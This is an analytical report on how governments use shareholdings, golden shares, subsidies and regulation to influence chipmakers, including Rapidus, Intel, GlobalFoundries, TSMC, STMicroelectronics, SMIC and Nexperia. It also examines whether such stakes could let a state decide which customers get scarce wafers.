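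But a cautious customer would look beyond the 11.5% and see that the state has supplied more than half of the capital, holds a golden share and pays for the research. Murakami answered that private shareholders have more than 80% of the votes in normal times, and that the state would use the golden share only for economic security. But METI's criteria also let the minister block a decision that would make the semiconductor aims hard to achieve.

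The argument is weaker for lenders, because a bank will usually feel safer if the state has a strong interest in the borrower's survival. Rapidus hopes to borrow more than 2 trillion yen from private lenders, partly with state guarantees. Indo, a panel member from Tokyo Gas, similarly warned that if the state sold its shares early, investors might doubt that its support would continue.

Private companies invested 167.6 billion yen in Rapidus in February, well above the 130 billion that METI had expected when it selected the company. METI had already made the golden share a public condition, so the veto evidently did not deter them. Their investment doesn't show that a larger state vote would have deterred them. Many of the investors are big Japanese companies with their own reasons to support a national project. Mori had told the panel in 2025 that most existing investors had put in little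 more than a courtesy amount.

### What the critics wanted

Indo agreed that the state should hold less than half of the votes but wanted its share to be close to half. Indo argued that with a very low percentage, the government could not answer to the public for the money it had invested. METI settled on a far lower percentage and relied on the golden share and the emergency rights. This arrangement protects the state against a takeover or a collapse, but gives it less influence if the company does badly without nearing insolvency.

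Indo and Mori thought that quarterly reports would give the government too little information about Rapidus. They wanted the state to nominate outside directors, who would oversee management without running the business. Nohara worried that private investors would then ask for board seats too. Indo replied that the articles could limit the board's size and that shareholders could divide the seats according to their investment.

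The panel's opinion left open the option of appointing a state director later. If METI appoints one, that director would take part in board decisions that don't go to shareholders, such as a large supply contract. This could change the state's influence more than a few extra percentage points of votes would.

Indo also wanted a point at which the government would stop and make Rapidus rethink, because losses in the chip industry can grow quickly if nobody intervenes. METI accepted part of this. It must check progress before each new payment, and the panel recommended that METI reconsider whether to continue if serious problems arise. But METI has not set a date or level of losses at which support would end automatically.

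Mori asked whether taxpayers would get their money back. Officials answered that the state expects a return on its shares but not on all of its research spending. A share of future profits seems a modest return for the risk, because the ceilings on research spending through fiscal 2026 total more than nine times the 250 billion yen IPA has invested. METI justifies the support mainly by the benefit of having the factory in Japan.

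### Conditions on the aid

The selection rules protect technology in more detail than they protect supply. Rapidus must have a system for managing technical information and take specified measures to stop its core technology from leaking. The rules also require cybersecurity measures for the factory and the chips, and foreign laws must not interfere with the project. These duties cover a gap in the golden share, because some leaks, such as an engineer taking files to a competitor, would involve no contract or sale that IPA could veto.

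Rapidus had to show that it could obtain materials and equipment reliably and keep production going after a disaster. It must also try to include Japanese suppliers as far as possible. The criteria in the panel's opinion do not oblige Rapidus to reserve chips for Japanese buyers or to serve the government first in a shortage. According to METI, Rapidus's plan promises active efforts to find customers in Japan, but this promise does not oblige the company to supply them.

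The Japanese government gets far more information about Rapidus than the US government now gets as a shareholder in Intel. METI monitors the proportion of chips that work, the speed of the production line, sales, cash and the business of board meetings. The ministry must report to the panel at least every three months for the time being, and can ask Rapidus to change its plan.

The government can enforce these conditions through its payments to Rapidus. Parliament must approve the money each year, and METI must then confirm that Rapidus still needs it and is making enough progress. METI has not yet fixed the details of its support for fiscal 2027 and 2028, which depend on that progress and on how much private money Rapidus raises. METI will keep this power for as long as Rapidus needs public money, which is until about the end of the decade under the company's own plan. The US Commerce Department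 gave up this kind of power over Intel in August 2025.

### The golden share after a listing

Rapidus plans to list its shares around fiscal 2031 (Jiji Press, *Japan Govt to Invest 100 B. Yen in Chipmaker Rapidus*, 2025). METI's terms do not end the golden share at the listing. Indo argued that the veto would matter most after the listing, when an outsider could try to buy control on the stock market. She cited the oil and gas company INPEX, which has a golden share, as a precedent. She wanted Rapidus to issue its golden share well before the listing so that investors would know what they were buying.

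If Rapidus went public, IPA's veto over share transfers would lose its effect, because a listed company's shares must trade freely and Rapidus would no longer approve each transfer. A foreign buyer could then build a large stake without IPA's consent. A later merger would still need that consent, however, and once the buyer held 5% of the votes, IPA could veto the election of directors, so the buyer might own most of Rapidus without being able to choose its board.

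If no private shareholder held 5% after the listing, IPA would lose its veto over directors until one did. Its veto over core technology would not change.

The state also has some control over whether Rapidus lists its shares. To list, Rapidus would have to remove the limits on share transfers from its articles, which requires IPA's consent. If the shareholders could not agree on the changes, IPA could decide.

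Indo expected the state to sell its shares slowly after the listing, to avoid pushing down the price. The state could sell all its other shares and keep the golden share, because the veto does not depend on the size of its investment. The panel allowed for the whole design to be revised as the business and investors' views of it change, so the terms in force in 2031 may differ from those of 2026.

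## Other state holdings, from TSMC to the smaller US stakes

The US stake in Intel and Japan's stake in Rapidus are too new to show how governments use shares in chipmakers over the long term. Taiwan has held shares in TSMC since 1987. France and Italy have owned part of STMicroelectronics, one of Europe's largest makers of chips for cars and industry, for about as long. Chinese state companies are the main shareholders of SMIC, China's largest foundry, and Abu Dhabi has been the main owner of GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, since 2009. These governments have used their shares mostly to choose directors. When they wanted to decide where a factory went or what technology it used, they usually relied on regulation or money.

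| Company | State holder | Stake | Influence over the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Taiwan's National Development Fund | 6.4% (2025) | One director of ten |
| STMicroelectronics | France and Italy, through a joint company | 27.5% (2025) | Equal numbers of French and Italian nominees |
| SMIC | Several Chinese state companies and funds | About 23% (end of 2024) | Rights to nominate some directors |
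| GlobalFoundries | Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund | 72.8% (June 2026) | Enough votes to elect every director |

### TSMC

Taiwan's government supplied about 48% of TSMC's starting capital. Philips, the Dutch electronics company, supplied a little over a quarter, and Taiwanese investors supplied the rest. According to TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, some of those investors agreed only after senior officials pressed them. The state sold most of its shares as the company grew, but the National Development Fund, a government investment fund, still holds about 1.65 billion shares.

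The fund's shares carry one vote each, like all other TSMC shares, and the company has no golden share. In June 2024 shareholders elected the fund's representative, Kung Ming-hsin, to one of the ten board seats. He was then secretary-general of Taiwan's cabinet. TSMC's board approves spending on new factories, so the government sees those plans early and has a vote on them. At Intel, the US government has a similar percentage of the votes but no director.

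Taiwan has used its regulations, not its shares, to control where TSMC builds. In 2002 the government ended a ban on making chips from eight-inch wafers in China, but only for companies already mass-producing on larger, twelve-inch wafers in Taiwan, and their Chinese factories could use only much older processes. TSMC applied that year to build a plant in Shanghai and did not get final approval until 2004. In 2016 the government approved a more advanced TSMC factory in Nanjing, under rules that required its technology to be at least one generation behind TSMC's best in Taiwan.

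These rules applied to every Taiwanese chipmaker, so the government could have enforced them on TSMC even if it had sold all its shares. A state director might still have helped officials understand TSMC's plans, but board discussions are private, so outsiders cannot tell how much.

### STMicroelectronics

France and Italy hold their 27.5% of STMicroelectronics through a company called STMicroelectronics Holding. Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, and Italy's finance ministry each control half of it. If holders of two-thirds of all shares vote at a meeting, the 27.5% stake carries 41% of the votes cast, which is hard for other shareholders to outvote.

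STMicroelectronics is a Dutch company with two boards. A managing board runs the business, and a supervisory board oversees it, approves major plans and proposes the chief executive, whom shareholders then appoint. A pact between the two states lets each propose the same number of supervisory board members. It also requires both to agree before the holding company acts, so neither can use the joint votes against the other's wishes.

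In 2025 Italy tried to act without that agreement. Its government had lost confidence in the French chief executive, Jean-Marc Chery, after a sharp fall in sales and a lawsuit in which American investors accused the company of misleading them. Italian officials also feared that cuts would hit Italy harder than France. In April the supervisory board declined to nominate Marcello Sala, a senior official whom Italy had chosen for a seat. Italy's finance minister, Giancarlo Giorgetti, called the refusal unacceptable and said the government no longer supported Chery. The board publicly backed Chery, whom shareholders had reappointed for three years in 2024, and he was still in office at the end of 2025.

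Italy owned half of the company's largest block of shares but could neither remove the chief executive nor get its own candidate nominated. It would probably have managed both with French support. The pact protects each country from the other and gives the managers some freedom when the two disagree.

Subsidies have given Italy a more direct influence over where STMicroelectronics builds. In 2024 the European Commission let Italy pay 2 billion euros towards a plant in Catania, Sicily. France already had permission to subsidise a factory at Crolles, near Grenoble. Each government supported a plant on its own territory without needing the other's vote.

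### SMIC

SMIC has no controlling shareholder, as it told investors when it listed in Shanghai in 2020. At the end of 2024 Datang, a state-owned telecoms group, held about 14%, and the two national chip funds together held roughly 9%. Under contracts made when they invested, Datang and the first fund can also nominate directors and buy enough of any new share issue to keep their percentage stakes.

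Datang used its votes openly in 2011. SMIC's chairman, Jiang Shangzhou, died in June, when the managers were divided between the chief executive, David Wang, and the chief operating officer, Simon Yang. At the annual meeting two days after Jiang's death, Datang voted against Wang's re-election as a director, and he lost his seat. He resigned as chief executive in July. Yang, whom Datang was widely thought to favour, left soon afterwards, and the board chose a chairman and a chief executive from outside both camps. Datang had enough votes to remove a chief executive but apparently could not install the successor it wanted.

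Finance probably gives the state more influence than those votes do. SMIC makes its most advanced chips at a subsidiary in Shanghai, SMIC South. In 2020 two national and two Shanghai state funds agreed to raise their combined holding in it to 61.5%, leaving SMIC with 38.5%. SMIC kept control of the subsidiary's board, so it still decides how the factory runs. But SMIC needs partners like these for each new factory, which gives it good reason to build what they want. It can't easily replace them with foreign investors, because the United States restricts its access to American technology and bars Americans from buying its shares.

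These joint ventures complicate the distinction between holding shares and providing finance. The funds hold shares in SMIC South, with whatever votes the joint venture contract gives them. But they have more influence through deciding whether to pay for the next factory, and a state bank making loans would have that influence too.

The Communist Party also has a way to influence SMIC that doesn't depend on shares. Chinese company law requires firms to allow a party organisation and support its activities. Zhou Zixue, SMIC's chairman from 2015 to 2021, had been chief economist at the ministry that oversees the chip industry. Liu Xunfeng, chairman since 2023, had headed a state-owned chemicals group in Shanghai. Shareholders could have chosen both men for ordinary commercial reasons, since a chairman with government contacts is useful to any Chinese chipmaker. But the party manages the careers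 of senior people in state companies and ministries, so such a chairman may care more about its opinion than about the next shareholders' vote.

Chinese law would bind SMIC even if private investors owned every share. For example, the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support and assist state intelligence work.

If the state sold its 23% of SMIC, it would lose an easy way to remove directors and a first claim on new shares, but it would keep its stakes in the subsidiaries, its control over subsidies, its party organisation and its laws. This suggests the shares in the parent company explain a fairly small part of the state's influence, though the evidence is incomplete because party committees rarely publish what they discuss.

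### GlobalFoundries and Abu Dhabi

Mubadala, which invests for the government of Abu Dhabi, has more control over GlobalFoundries than any of these other states has over its chipmaker. At the end of June 2026 it held 399.6 million of the 548.7 million shares, or 72.8%, according to Mubadala's *Schedule 13G* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator. Six months earlier it held 81.0%, according to an annual report quoted in gfs-research's *Mubadala* (2026). Part of the fall came from a sale in May that raised about $1.8 billion. Cleary Gottlieb, a law firm that advised on the sale, describes the fund's aim as "sustainable financial returns" for the emirate's government in *Mubadala Technology Investment Company in Sale of GlobalFoundries Shares* (2026).

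Mubadala's record at GlobalFoundries fits that aim. In August 2018, when the fund owned the whole company, GlobalFoundries stopped developing 7-nanometre chips and left the most advanced processes to TSMC, Samsung and Intel. The company said it would concentrate on chips it could sell more profitably. Abu Dhabi had the votes to prevent this, and a government that wanted advanced chips for strategic reasons could have kept funding the work. Even when a state owns a chipmaker outright, it is hard to predict what the state will do without knowing its aims.

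The US government became a second state shareholder in GlobalFoundries in September 2026, when the company issued it 9.9 million shares. Rich (2026), in *GlobalFoundries (NASDAQ: GFS) revenue rises 13%*, reports that the share issue produced a $441 million non-cash charge and was the main reason for a $270 million quarterly loss.

That month Commerce also completed an award to the company of up to $375 million for research on chips for quantum computers (NIST, *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with GlobalFoundries*, 2026). NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the part of Commerce that runs the programme. The dates suggest that Commerce received the shares in exchange for this award. If so, it will have paid about $37.90 a share if it eventually hands over the full $375 million, and less if it doesn't. The charge works out at about $44.50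 a share, so even the full payment would be about 15% less than the shares were worth.

Tim Breen, the chief executive of GlobalFoundries, gave a higher figure for the government's stake, saying it would rise from 3% to 7% (Dina, 2026, *GlobalFoundries to run two Japan-funded fabs as US stake rises to 7%*). But 9.9 million shares are only about 1.8% of the company. In July GlobalFoundries had promised the government another 1% or so in connection with research on silicon photonics, which uses light to carry data between chips (GlobalFoundries, 2026). Together they come to just under 3%, so Breen was probably counting shares the company had agreed to issue but had not yet issued.

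The other 4% comes from an October 2026 deal. Japan will provide up to $21 billion for two new factories at the company's site in Malta, New York, under its trade agreement with the United States. Associated Press' *GlobalFoundries to open 2 new chip plants in New York* (2026) reports that President Trump said the government would receive shares "just as it did" for Intel. The company's statement, in Design & Reuse's *GlobalFoundries selected to operate two new semiconductor fabs in New York*, describes the transfer of about 4% as a separate agreement and mentions no payment for it. It also says that Commerce and the company are changing an existing CHIPS Act award to move $955 million to photonics, advanced packaging and other technologies.

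At $44.50 a share, 4% of GlobalFoundries is worth about $1 billion, close to the $955 million. This may be a coincidence, and the share price may have been different in October. But it would fit the Intel deal, in which the government took stock in return for money it had already promised.

A 7% stake would give the US government very little voting power in GlobalFoundries, because Mubadala owns most of the company. If GlobalFoundries issues new shares for the whole 7% and nothing else changes, Mubadala's stake will fall to about 67.7%. GlobalFoundries is a Cayman Islands company, and the law there normally requires two-thirds of the votes cast to change a company's articles. Mubadala would still have just enough votes to do this alone. A further sale by Mubadala would take it below two-thirds of all the shares, and the US government's votes could then occasionally affect the result.

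The new factories could give the US government more influence than its 7% stake in GlobalFoundries does. According to Dina, the government and Japanese interests will own the plants jointly, while GlobalFoundries runs them and earns fees for at least 20 years. The partners will decide before the end of 2028 whether to build the second plant. The government's shares would give it no vote on that question, but it presumably will have one as part-owner of the project. It can also negotiate what the operating contract requires. The factories will make chips for cars, industrial equipment and communications networks, not the processors that train AI models.

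### xLight

In December 2025 Commerce agreed in principle to give $150 million to xLight, a Californian start-up whose executive chairman, Pat Gelsinger, used to run Intel. Chipmakers print their finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and xLight wants to produce that light with a particle accelerator instead of the laser-heated drops of tin that today's machines use. NIST said Commerce would receive $150 million of equity in return.

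The stake could make the government xLight's largest shareholder, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Semiconductor Company xLight to Receive $150M in Federal Incentives* (Bowden, 2025). The sum is tiny compared with the Intel deal, but it has a much larger effect in a start-up, which may have no other source of money on that scale. Investors in start-ups usually negotiate rights beyond their votes, such as a veto over selling the company or issuing shares that rank ahead of theirs. Whether Commerce asked xLight for such rights is not public.

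Commerce signed xLight's final award on 2 June 2026. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS Incentives with xLight* (2026) covers the funding and the prototype, which xLight will build in Albany, New York, but does not mention equity. The government probably received its shares as planned, since they were part of the deal announced earlier.

### The seven letters of July 2026

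On 29 July 2026 Commerce signed letters of intent with seven companies for $874 million in research money, which NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies* divides as follows:

| Company | Up to | Research |
|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries | $300 million | Optical links built in beside AI processors |
| Kepler | $245 million | A new kind of memory for AI |
| Multibeam | $140 million | Stacking and connecting several chips |
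| Extropic | $75 million | Chips that use heat noise to solve problems of chance |
| Thintronics | $50 million | Insulating layers for fast connections |
| OBSIDIA Semiconductors | $34 million | Detecting counterfeit or malicious components |
| Aeluma | $30 million | Materials for lasers and light detectors |

As a condition of the funding, Commerce will receive a "minority, non-controlling equity stake" in each company. The announcement does not define the phrase or give the percentages, the price or the class of share. A minority stake is normally less than half of the company, and "non-controlling" normally means that the holder cannot direct the company's policies. A minority holder can sometimes have control, even with 30%, if the other shares are widely spread.

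A "non-controlling" stake can still give a minority shareholder considerable influence, through a board seat, monthly accounts or the right to veto a sale of the company. Japan has only 11.5% of the votes in Rapidus but can veto 13 kinds of decision. Intel's announcement of its deal expressly ruled out board seats and similar rights. Commerce may intend the same for the seven companies, but the term "non-controlling" does not commit it to that.

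Rigetti, a quantum computing company that signed a letter of intent in May, disclosed more about its terms. NIST announced that letter and others on 21 May, using the same "minority, non-controlling" wording (NIST, 2026). Rigetti (2026) told investors that it was to receive $100 million over three years and that Commerce was to receive common stock "in an amount consistent with" the award. Commerce could vote that stock against management unless it also signed a voting agreement like the one at Intel.

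The research money goes to a Rigetti subsidiary, but the stock is in the parent company. The government would therefore gain if any part of Rigetti's business did well, and could lose most of the stock's value even if the research succeeded. The arrangement makes financial sense for taxpayers, because the government can sell listed shares but not a research project.

NIST said that Commerce would examine the seven companies further before approving any payment, so their letters of intent are not final awards. In September, GlobalFoundries still described its photonics deal as a letter of intent. The agreements known to have closed come from earlier rounds. They include xLight's in June and three quantum awards of 8 September, to GlobalFoundries, Rigetti and D-Wave, another quantum computing company. D-Wave's award is for up to $100 million (NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization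 of CHIPS R&D Award with D-Wave* (2026)).

These stakes, like the one in Intel, depend on the CHIPS Act for their legal authority, so a court ruling that the Act never allows Commerce to take shares would put all of them in doubt. The smaller deals are easier to defend than Intel's in one respect. Commerce asked these companies for stock before it promised them money, so they could decline without losing an existing grant. The 4% stake in GlobalFoundries may be closer to the Intel case, if the company gave it in exchange for changes to its old award.

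Commerce also keeps more influence over a company that hasn't yet received most of its funding. If Commerce pays Rigetti in stages over the three years, it can withhold a payment when the research falls behind, an option it gave up with Intel's CHIPS Act grant. For a small company with little revenue, the next payment is likely to matter more than the government's vote.

### Nexperia

In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took power over Nexperia, a chipmaker in which it owned no shares. Nexperia is based in Nijmegen and makes simple chips that carmakers use in huge numbers. The Chinese company Wingtech owns it. On 30 September the economy minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an order under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 emergency law, and he announced it on 12 October. The order let him block or reverse company decisions for up to a year if they could harm Nexperia's future in Europe or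 the supply of its chips, for instance by moving technology or machines abroad. Separately, at the request of Nexperia's other managers, an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and put almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an administrator. These powers went well beyond anything the US government can do as a shareholder in Intel, but they did not extend to Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, which packaged most of its chips. China banned exports from that plant in early October, carmakers warned that they would have to stop production, and on 19 November Karremans suspended his order.

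## Whether shares could decide who gets chips

A government can bring a chipmaker customers when its factories have spare capacity, or decide which customers get chips when capacity is short. Finding customers takes chips from no one, but deciding between them, known as customer allocation, usually takes chips from a buyer who has a contract for them. The US government has worked hard to find customers for Intel since 2025, but there is no public sign that it has tried to choose between them.

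### Finding customers for Intel

In July 2025, Intel warned that it might stop developing 14A, its next manufacturing process, if it could not win a significant outside customer. Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business had signed up for some foundry work, but Intel did not yet have a big foundry customer, according to CRN's *Intel's US Equity Deal*. Before August, while the government still owned no Intel shares, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had been asking technology executives how they could help the company, and the ideas included deals between Intel and TSMC, AMD or Micron. When Intel announced the government's stake, the heads of Microsoft, Dell, HP and Amazon's cloud business praised it, but none promised new orders.

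Apple is the most important case. Its chief executive, Tim Cook, went to meetings in Washington in August 2025 to argue against a proposed 100% tariff on imported chips. The Wall Street Journal reported in *The White House Made Fixing Intel Its Pet Project. It’s Working* (July 2026) that President Trump and Lutnick used those meetings to urge Cook to have Intel make some of Apple's chips. Apple won an exemption after promising to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in the United States, though it had already planned many of those investments (MacRumors, *Apple Agreed to Intel Chips Amid White House Tariff Talks*, 2026).

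Hess (2026), in *Trump admin reportedly urged Apple to procure chips from Intel*, suggests that Apple may have avoided the tariff partly by agreeing to work with Intel. The public evidence supports only the claim that the tariff and working with Intel came up in the same talks. No published document makes one a condition of the other. The talks took place in the same month as the share deal, so the government may not have owned any Intel shares when Trump and Lutnick made their request.

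Trump announced on social media in June 2026 that Intel was working with Apple. Intel would not comment on "a potential Apple–Intel agreement" and Apple did not immediately respond, according to CBS News' *Intel shares leap after Trump says it's working with Apple*. Intel's stock rose by $12.72 that morning. The president's announcement gave the government a paper gain of about $3.6 billion on the roughly 284 million shares that Commerce held outright.

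A person familiar with the talks told the Journal that Intel would make chips for Mac laptops and iPhones. eWeek's *White House Encouraged Apple to Use Intel Foundry* (2026) notes that neither company has disclosed which chips, how many or when, and that Apple will probably keep most of its production at TSMC. The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo expected Intel to make mainly the cheaper Mac processors, according to Cult of Mac.

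The government's role in the other deals is less clear. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, announced a $2 billion investment in Intel on 18 August 2025, four days before the government signed its own agreement. In September, Nvidia announced a $5 billion investment and a plan to buy custom data centre processors from Intel. The plan made Nvidia a customer for chips that Intel designs but did not commit it to having Intel manufacture Nvidia's own AI processors. In April 2026, SpaceX said Intel would join its Terafab project to make high-performance chips on a large scale.

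According to MacRumors, the administration pressed Nvidia and SpaceX as it had pressed Apple. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said when he announced Nvidia's investment in Intel that the administration had not been involved. Both accounts may be true, since officials could have told Nvidia they wanted Intel to succeed but stayed out of the negotiations. Intel has also found customers without any reported help from the administration. In its second-quarter results, it announced that it would develop and manufacture a processor with Fortinet, a network security company.

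The money mattered as well as the orders. Intel executives said they would have had to cut investment sharply without the funds from the government, Nvidia and SoftBank, according to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site that summarised the Journal's report.

That summary also describes how closely officials follow Intel's business. Lip-Bu Tan, the chief executive, visits the Commerce Department about once a month and regularly updates Lutnick by phone on customer relations. Intel's finance chief briefs Bill Frauenhofer, the department's lead official on chips, every quarter. Frauenhofer's staff meet Intel managers in Washington and California to check progress on new manufacturing technology. Commerce is also pressing Intel to expand its chip-packaging plant in New Mexico.

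The share agreement gives Commerce no right to any of this. Intel apparently provides it because it wants the government's support. A Commerce lawyer had offered the directors that support, including with customers, when they were considering the deal. The government therefore has much more information about Intel's customers than its rights as a stockholder provide. An official who wanted to interfere in customer allocation would need the same information.

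So far the orders have been small. Intel's foundry business had revenue of $6.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 58% on a year earlier, but Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026) notes that this includes work for other parts of Intel. In the second quarter, foundry revenue was $5.8 billion, and Intel subtracted $5.5 billion of sales between its own units from the company total. If nearly all of those were foundry sales, outside customers brought in about $0.3 billion, or 5% of the foundry's revenue. Intel's report for that quarter, *Form 10-Q* (2026), still lists the effort to win "demand commitments from potential significant external customers" for 14A among its risks.

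The tariff was the government's main leverage over Apple, and it would have worked equally well if the government had owned no shares in Intel. The shares gave the government a financial reason to use that leverage to help Intel, and it will have that reason as long as it holds them.

### Moving a fifth of the wafers

Suppose a foundry makes 10,000 advanced wafers a month and sells 4,000 of them to a foreign chip designer, under a contract with 18 months left. The state wants 2,000 of those wafers to go to a domestic AI company.

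The example assumes that the AI company can order at once and has a finished chip design that fits this factory's process, without which it could not use the wafers. If the company instead buys finished processors from a designer such as Nvidia, the state would have to influence the designer's sales. Even if the company orders at once, an advanced wafer usually spends three months or more in the factory.

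| Route | Intel | Rapidus | Foundry with a golden share like US Steel's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | About 5.6%, which Commerce must normally cast with the board | 11.5% in normal times | None, but the president picks one director |
| Vetoes | None | Possible if a supply contract reveals core technology | None over customers, but several over plants and investment |
| Contract terms | No supply terms in the share agreement | METI could add some to future aid | Only if the security agreement includes them |
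| Law | Priority orders and export licences | Approval of changes to the production plan | Priority orders and export licences |
| Informal pressure | Regular contact with Intel's managers | Regular contact, but METI fears scaring customers | A threat to refuse consent for something else |

#### Intel

Stockholder votes don't decide who gets Intel's chips, because Intel's managers sign supply contracts without asking the stockholders. A stockholder could propose that Intel serve American buyers first, but if the board opposed the proposal, Commerce would have to vote against it.

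Commerce has more power as the export regulator. If the foreign buyer's chips are advanced enough to need an export licence, Commerce could refuse one, and the buyer would probably stop ordering. Intel could then use the 2,000 wafers itself or sell them to anyone it liked, because export rules don't let Commerce direct them to a particular domestic buyer.

Lutnick could also simply ask Tan. Intel still expects Secure Enclave payments and wants the government's help with customers, so it would take the request seriously. The easiest way to comply might be to fill the foreign buyer's order as planned and give up some of the wafers meant for Intel's own processors, which take up most of its production.

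That would be expensive at the moment because Intel cannot make enough server processors for AI data centres. Tan told investors in October 2026 that he was "disappointed" by the shortfall (Martin, 2026, *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand*). He blamed production problems with a process called Intel 3, a shortage of packaging materials and an explosion that killed two workers at a factory in Israel.

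Intel is therefore already deciding who gets scarce chips. An executive at a company that installs Intel systems told Martin that he had seen no shortage. He suspected that computer makers such as Dell and Supermicro had the right allocations for ordinary business customers, while the largest cloud companies would take everything Intel had. Intel has also converted some capacity from 18A, its newest process, back to Intel 3 to make more server chips, according to the analyst Luke Lin, cited in *Podcast highlights* (Chang, 2026). The shortage would have been a good opportunity for the government to use its stake to favour particular buyers, but the reported reasons for these choices are commercial or technical.

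#### Rapidus

Rapidus has not begun mass production, so Japan could settle who gets Rapidus's chips before the company has sold its capacity. IPA's votes would not help with this. Its emergency rights could let it replace the directors, but only if Rapidus is in serious trouble. A Japanese AI company's need for chips would not count as serious trouble, and new directors would still have to deal with the contracts already signed.

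With its golden share, IPA could at most block a supply contract that gave a foreign buyer access to core technology. Blocking the contract could keep the buyer from getting wafers, but it would not make Rapidus offer them to the Japanese company.

Public money would be more effective than shares. METI could make its next payments conditional on Rapidus reserving up to a fifth of its output for buyers in Japan during a shortage. Foreign customers would know about the reserve before they signed, so they could ask for a lower price or order less, and nobody would lose wafers already promised to them. METI could attach this condition to a grant without owning any shares. The fear that Rapidus would lose foreign customers probably deters METI more than any gap in its powers.

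#### A golden share like US Steel's

US Steel's golden share mainly protects plants, jobs and investment, and selling to a foreign customer does not threaten any of them. The government would therefore have no direct veto over such a sale.

The state could, however, trade its consent to one decision for a favour on another. Suppose the foundry wants to idle an old production line that loses $30 million a month, and an official hints that consent would come sooner if the AI company got its wafers. If the foundry expects to pay the foreign buyer $20 million a month in compensation, giving the AI company that buyer's wafers is cheaper than waiting. Rules like Belgium's, which set a deadline and require the state to give reasons, would make such a bargain much harder.

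A government could also write a golden share that covers customer contracts. If the foundry needed consent for any contract covering more than a tenth of its output, the government could block the renewal of the foreign buyer's contract and then block contracts with other foreign buyers. At $20,000 a wafer, leaving 2,000 wafers a month unmade would cost the foundry $40 million a month in sales. It would soon offer them to the AI company, which could demand a low price because it would know the foundry had few other choices. A series of vetoes can therefore have nearly the same effect as ordering the foundry to supply the AI company, at the expense of the foundry's other shareholders.

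### Contracts and directors

The foreign buyer has a contract for its 4,000 wafers, and a shareholder's request does not excuse the foundry from fulfilling it. If the foundry delivers only half, the buyer can claim compensation and may be able to recover money it paid in advance. The amount depends on the contract, since many supply contracts limit damages or exclude lost profits. Such contracts often excuse a company that has to obey a government order, but a minister's telephone call does not count as one. A foundry under pressure might therefore ask the government to make its demand legally binding.

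Long-term contracts also reduce the capacity that anyone can redirect. Apple has been securing supplies through them, according to Chang. Intel's finance chief said in December 2026 that some foundry customers were considering buying shares in Intel (EconoTimes' *Intel CFO Says Foundry Clients Are Considering Equity Investments*). A customer that buys shares will probably want guaranteed capacity in return, which would leave less for a government to redirect.

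Directors' duties offer limited protection. Intel's directors must act in the interests of the company and all its stockholders, so they could not give away wafers merely because one stockholder wanted them to. But Delaware courts usually accept a business decision that directors make honestly, with reasonable information and no personal interest in it. Intel's board could argue, perhaps correctly, that keeping the government's goodwill was worth more than the foreign buyer's orders. A legal challenge would be more likely to succeed if a director had acted to keep their job or if the board had never considered the cost.

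A state with enough shares to control a chipmaker would take on duties to the other stockholders. In Delaware, a controlling stockholder that gets a benefit the others don't share may have to show that the arrangement was fair to them, unless independent directors or the other stockholders properly approved it. Since 2025, Delaware law has treated a stockholder as controlling only if it has a majority of the votes, the right to elect a majority of the board, or at least a third of the votes along with real power over management. The US government has far less than a third of the votes at Intel, so it can press for favours without these duties. If it bought enough shares to control the board, other stockholders could argue that redirecting wafers served its policy at their expense, although suing the federal government would raise further difficulties.

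Japanese law does not impose a general duty of this kind on large shareholders, but a court can cancel a resolution if votes cast by a shareholder with a special interest in it made the result grossly unfair. Supply contracts rarely go to a shareholders' vote, so this rule would seldom help a foreign buyer.

### Foreign customers

When Intel announced the stake, it warned investors that the government's shareholding could harm its business abroad. It also reported that sales outside the United States made up 76% of its 2024 revenue. If foreign buyers came to believe Washington could take their chips in a shortage, most of Intel's sales could be affected.

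The figure is an imprecise guide to where Intel's chips are used, because Intel assigns sales to countries largely by where it sends the bill, and many of its chips go to manufacturers in Asia whose computers end up in America. It also consists almost entirely of sales of Intel's own processors, while the example is about foundry wafers. It is still a fair measure of how many customers have to deal with foreign governments, some of which might retaliate or encourage their companies to buy elsewhere.

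A foundry customer can't switch factories quickly, and in a shortage TSMC and Samsung may have no spare capacity. The state can therefore take a customer's wafers most easily when the customer can't get them elsewhere. The harm to Intel comes later, when the customer chooses a foundry for its next chip. Intel has few outside customers and is trying to persuade large ones to rely on it, so even one forced transfer could lose it orders worth much more than the 2,000 wafers.

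Intel warned that having the government as a large stockholder could bring extra obligations under foreign subsidy laws. The European Union's Foreign Subsidies Regulation, for example, lets the European Commission investigate companies that have received money from governments outside the EU, and impose remedies if the money distorts competition in Europe. The regulation would apply to the money and not to the choice of customers. But if Intel diverted wafers from a European buyer at Washington's request, Intel would find it harder to argue that Washington was an ordinary investor.

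### Future money and managers' expectations

Shares could still affect who gets chips in two ways that the example leaves out. First, a struggling chipmaker often needs more money, and a government that already owns part of it has a reason to provide some and ask for more in return. The next agreement could reserve wafers for American buyers even though the first did not. Second, managers may do what the government wants without being asked. A chief executive who visits the Commerce Department every month knows what officials want and can put an American AI company first in the queue without anyone leaving a record.

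The prospect of future funding gives a government strong leverage, but it could attach the same condition to a share purchase, a loan or a grant. Intel also depends on the government less than it did in 2025. According to Martin, it raised $20 billion by selling stock in August 2026, more than twice what the government had promised in the share deal. Rapidus has no comparable alternative to government money yet, so the argument that future funding gives the government leverage is much stronger in Japan.

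It is harder to tell whether shares make managers more obedient, because companies without a government shareholder also listen to officials. Huang, for example, returned to Nvidia in November 2026, a day after Trump called for it. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) states that he had resigned a little over a week earlier amid reports about alleged affairs, including one with a suspected Chinese intelligence operative. Nvidia said that its board had received "input from senior levels of the United States government" and was confident that his return posed no security risk. The board had a good reason to ask about a suspected spy, but the episode shows that a chip company may consult officials on its most important appointment even when the government is not a major shareholder.

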